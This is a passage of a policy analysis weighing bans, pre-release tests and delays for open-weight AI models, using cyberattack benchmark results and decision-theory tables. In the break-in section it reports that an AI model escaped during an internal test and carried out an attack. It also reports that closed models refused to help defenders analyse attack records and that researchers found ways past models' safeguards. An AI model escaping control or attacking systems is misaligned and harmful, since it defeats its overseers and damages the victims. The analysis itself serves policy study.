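In Anthropic's statement, Amodei listed two dangers and argued that a ban would address neither. He worried most that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. He thought it didn't matter whether anyone published the weights of such models, since the most dangerous one might go secretly to the Chinese army.

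His second worry was that people might use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves might pursue harmful goals. He thought open models could be riskier in this respect, but he did not expect a ban that applied to American businesses to stop attackers.

Instead, he proposed limits on chips and distillation mainly to address the first danger and mandatory tests to address the second. The tests would come before release and cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He said testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation out of self-interest, at least on biological weapons.

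Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter, including that open models expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disputed the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared that it would help attackers more, because an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted to settle such questions by testing.

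Critics saw Amodei's proposals as an indirect ban. A writer in Just Security argued that officials could use unproven accusations of distillation to exclude Chinese models while approving American ones. That objection applies to the distillation rule but not to the tests, which the writer also recommended. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

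### Two lessons from one break-in

People on both sides cited the Hugging Face break-in. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The closed models they tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with the open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Nvidia said the episode showed that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves.

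People who worry about open models were more struck by the attack. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that many saw it as a sign that worse attacks would follow once open models catch up with the closed ones that carried it out.

A ban on Chinese models would not have prevented the break-in, because an American company's model carried it out. A test before release would not have prevented it either, because the model escaped during an internal test, before any outside auditor would have seen it. The case for open models is also narrower than Nvidia implied, because a closed model's provider could fix its refusals. Commey suggests giving identified responders emergency access. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders keep a vetted model of their own in reserve. The episode shows that at least one defender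 needed such a model, but not how many attackers would use one.

### What tests can settle

The rival claims made between July and November fall into the three kinds that officials need to keep apart:

| Claim | Made by | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 gives attackers significantly more ability | Anthropic | Testable | Comparing attackers who have it with attackers who don't |
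| Broad access helps defenders more than attackers | The industry letter's signatories | Partly testable | Timing how fast each side produces working attacks and installed fixes |
| Moonshot distilled Fable 5 | American officials | Testable | Account records and dates |
| A ban on business use would not stop criminals | Amodei | Forecast | Only experience with a ban |
| Removing Chinese models later would take years | House chairs | Forecast | Only an attempt to remove them |
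| Concentrated power is a worse danger than misuse | LeCun | Value judgement, with a forecast inside it | No test |

Several organisations have tested the first claim in part. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. In one test, ExploitBench, the model has to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In another, it had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other results below come from Z.ai, as reported by Baptista and Chen, and from Anthropic, as cited by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*.

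| Test | Open model | Closed model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, of 41 | Kimi K3: 0 | Leading models: 20 on average | AISI and CAISI |
| Steps completed in the network attack, of 32 | Kimi K3: 17; GLM-5.2: 11 | Leading models: 28.5 | AISI and CAISI |
| Finding and confirming flaws | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench score | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
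| Working attacks in 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 | Anthropic |

Anthropic and Z.ai have opposite interests, but their results are consistent. GLM-5.3 was about as good at building attacks as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April, and well behind the newer Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had 56 successes to GLM-5.3's 50, but that gap is too small to show it was better. If the two models were equally good and the attempts independent, a gap at least that large would appear more than half the time.

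The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so CAISI (2026) concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems. The model completed the whole attack in one of ten tries, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

These scores still don't measure marginal risk. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability, but a criminal would normally face those safeguards. For a criminal who can't get past them, the right comparison is between GLM-5.3 and whatever weaker tools he already has. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple tricks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Anthropic's protected models. But The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

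A better test would resemble the Active Site trial in biology. Researchers would randomly assign people with some computing skill to attack a defended network with or without GLM-5.3. They would also randomly assign others to defend a network with or without the model, which would test the industry letter's claim about defenders.

Lambert replied to Anthropic on 6 October that, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. As with GPT-2, a short quiet period is weak evidence, but the evidence grows stronger if the quiet continues. Suppose that if GLM-5.3 seriously helps criminals, there is a 15 per cent chance each month that someone will publicly trace a serious attack to it. An official who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the model seriously helps criminals would lower that estimate to 46 per cent after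 one quiet month and 12 per cent after twelve. If investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, even a quiet year would be much weaker evidence.

Joshua Saxe, who led work on AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that AI has so far favoured defenders, which supports opponents of the restrictions. He also expects states to retrain open models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons, which supports the proposal. His field is closer to the question than the laureates' field.

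### When a disagreement changes the decision

Officials have to act before all this is settled, but they may not need to know which adviser is right. Let p be the probability that a model is harmful, L the loss from releasing a harmful model, and C the loss from restricting a harmless one. On average, releasing costs p × L and restricting costs (1 − p) × C. Restricting is better when

p > C ÷ (C + L).

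If releasing a harmful model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, C is 1, L is 9 and the threshold is 10 per cent.

| Adviser's probability of harm | Expected loss from restricting | Expected loss from releasing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.18 | Release |
| 15% | 0.85 | 1.35 | Restrict |
| 40% | 0.60 | 3.60 | Restrict |
| 60% | 0.40 | 5.40 | Restrict |

Estimates of 15 and 60 per cent are further apart than estimates of 2 and 40 per cent, but advisers who hold the first two would both recommend restricting the model. An official who hears from them can restrict it without working out who is right. Advisers at 2 and 40 per cent would recommend different things, so the decision depends on which of them is right, and more evidence is worth gathering.

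The threshold depends on values, since C and L include things like lost competition and lost lives. If releasing a harmful model is 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the threshold is 1 per cent, and even the adviser who estimates 2 per cent should support restriction. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the adviser who estimates 40 per cent should support release. So it makes sense for officials to decide roughly how bad each mistake would be before asking scientists for probabilities. Otherwise, a scientist who says only that a model is "too dangerous" is also choosing the threshold for them.

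The formula also assumes that restriction prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a share d, the threshold becomes C ÷ (C + d × L). People abroad and American criminals could still download Kimi K3 after an American ban. If a ban would prevent a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises from 10 to 53 per cent, and the adviser at 40 per cent should oppose it. This calculation expresses Amodei's argument against a ban, and it explains how someone who takes the danger seriously can reach the same conclusion as LeCun.

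### Testing first

Officials can also test a model before deciding. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of harmful models but also, by mistake, 20 per cent of harmless ones. Each adviser should then revise his probability as follows:

| Before the test | If the model passes | If the test flags it | Does the test change his advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 8% | No, release either way |
| 15% | 2% | 44% | Yes |
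| 40% | 8% | 75% | Yes |
| 60% | 16% | 87% | No, restrict either way |

The test is useful to the two advisers in the middle. The sceptic, who starts at 2 per cent, would be right to dismiss a failed test as a probable false alarm, and the most worried adviser would be right not to trust a pass. A test with half as many false alarms would raise the sceptic's estimate after a failure to 16 per cent, enough to change his mind. A test that missed 5 per cent of harmful models instead of 10 would lower the worried adviser's estimate after a pass to 9 per cent, just enough to change his mind.

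Officials can therefore ask each adviser in advance what result would change his recommendation, and design the test around the answers. If no pass would change Hinton's recommendation, or no failure would change LeCun's, the test can't settle their dispute, though it may still help the officials.

Testing can be quick and inexpensive by government standards. AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official, estimates that a robust programme at CAISI would cost about $60 million a year. According to the article, CAISI also tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week, but the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

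### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), studied choices such as whether to build on a wilderness. If building turns out to be a mistake, nobody can restore the land, but someone who waits can still build later with better information. They showed that this is a reason to hold back even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting.

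Publishing weights is a step of this kind. An adviser who puts the probability of harm at 5 per cent, below the 10 per cent threshold, would release the model if the only choices were now or never, at an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. But suppose a six-month delay would mean a loss of 0.2, and tests in the meantime would show for certain whether the model is harmful. He should then wait, because he would lose 0.2 instead of an expected 0.45. On these figures, anyone who puts the risk above about 2 per cent should prefer a delay to immediate release.

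The argument depends on learning something during the delay. If nobody runs the tests, giving up the 0.2 brings no benefit. The argument also fails if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime, and it leaves out anything that waiting makes hard to reverse, such as customers' dependence on a few closed suppliers. The House chairs made the opposite argument about reversibility, saying that removing Chinese models would take years, so letting companies adopt them is also hard to reverse.

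Only whoever controls a model's weights can choose to delay their release. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening the model to users, compared with the 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and the release of its largest version. Washington could not extend those eleven days. However, Z.ai chose to delay GLM-5.3 while it ran tests, which suggests that Chinese developers see some value in waiting.

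### Whom a delay holds up

Commey's paper responds to the case for withholding models. A state or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a model, distill it or find a foreign equivalent, but a small hospital usually can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers.

Commey models this with two rates. In his main example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, 61 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would have found one. Releasing the model immediately would therefore give it to the remaining 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders.

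Commey's model has a third group, opportunists with no other way to get such a tool, and release gives nearly all of them something new. These are the people Hinton worries about when he mentions criminal gangs. Release also stops favouring defenders if the AI model is much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but gain five times as much from the AI model, so release helps them more.

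He compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for selected defenders followed by release in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and unrestricted release in 7 per cent. These percentages aren't probabilities, because he invented the values. Permanent control was best in 32 per cent of cases when he widened the ranges and in 8 per cent when he narrowed them.

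The paper is more useful for working out whether a head start is long enough. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders put protections in place, λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance that a defender is ready before the attackers and before public release is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ)).

In Commey's main example, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5 a year), and the attackers' rate, λ, is 0.95 a year. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity. At the example's rates, a four-month head start would give a defender a 50 per cent chance of being ready in time, and a seven-month head start a 63 per cent chance. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), even a one-year head start would give only an 11 per cent chance.

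Anthropic tried this policy when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. A flaw stops being dangerous only when users have installed the fix, so the number found doesn't show how much the head start achieved.

### A ban, mandatory tests or no new rule

The same figures can compare the options that officials had in 2026. Suppose again that C is 1 and L is 9, that American rules alone prevent a tenth of the harm from a foreign open model, and that the test flags 90 per cent of harmful models and 20 per cent of harmless ones. The table gives the expected loss for a sceptic who puts the risk at 2 per cent and a worried adviser who puts it at 40 per cent:

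| Policy | Sceptic (2%) | Worried adviser (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0.18 | 3.60 |
| Ban on American use of Chinese open models | 1.14 | 3.84 |
| American test that bars failing models from the American market | 0.36 | 3.40 |
| Test that every country enforces before release | 0.21 | 0.48 |

The ban is the worst option for both advisers. The worried adviser would need to believe that it prevents more than a sixth of the harm to prefer it to doing nothing. A purely American test helps him only slightly, for the same reason. A test that binds every developer, including Chinese ones, cuts his expected loss by 3.12 and raises the sceptic's by only 0.03 compared with no rule, so it is the natural compromise. It is also the hardest to achieve. According to an article in Just Security, China already requires developers to pass an official assessment before offering AI to its public, but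 that assessment is about political content.

None of the scientists has given these probabilities, and apart from Amodei's the placements below are inferences from what they have said about open models:

| Scientist | Belief that matters most here | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Criminals can cheaply adapt published weights | Mandatory tests, and closed weights for the most capable models |
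| Bengio | Nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe | Mandatory tests under a regulator, with an agreement that includes China |
| LeCun | AI helps defenders as well as criminals, and language models will level off | No new rule |
| Ng | Governments should regulate uses of AI, not models | No new rule on models |
| Li | The right degree of openness depends on the case | Tests, so that officials can tell the cases apart |
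| Amodei | Open models may be riskier, but a ban would miss the attackers | Mandatory tests of all capable models |

None of these beliefs gives a reason to think that banning American companies from using Chinese models would stop attackers. The case for a ban has to rest on a different danger, that the models harm their users. There is some evidence of this. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by CrowdStrike, a security company that also signed the industry letter, that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely flawed code when a request involved subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 may not have the same fault, but researchers can test for it.

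A restriction works much better against this danger, because a model can't put flawed code into a system if the owner doesn't use that model. That favours the House chairs' narrower proposal. If keeping Chinese models out of federal and other sensitive systems costs a tenth as much as a general ban and prevents nearly all the harm there, and the loss from a harmful model is still 9, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. Anyone who puts the chance of a serious compromise at even 2 per cent should then support the restriction, whatever they believe about criminals.

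Officials can also estimate part of the restriction's downside. On Raschka's index, the best American open model trailed closed models by 84 more days than the best Chinese one, so a contractor who has to use an open model and can't use a Chinese one would lose about 84 days of progress. Deciding where the restriction should stop is harder, because code that a start-up writes with a Chinese model may later end up with a defence contractor.
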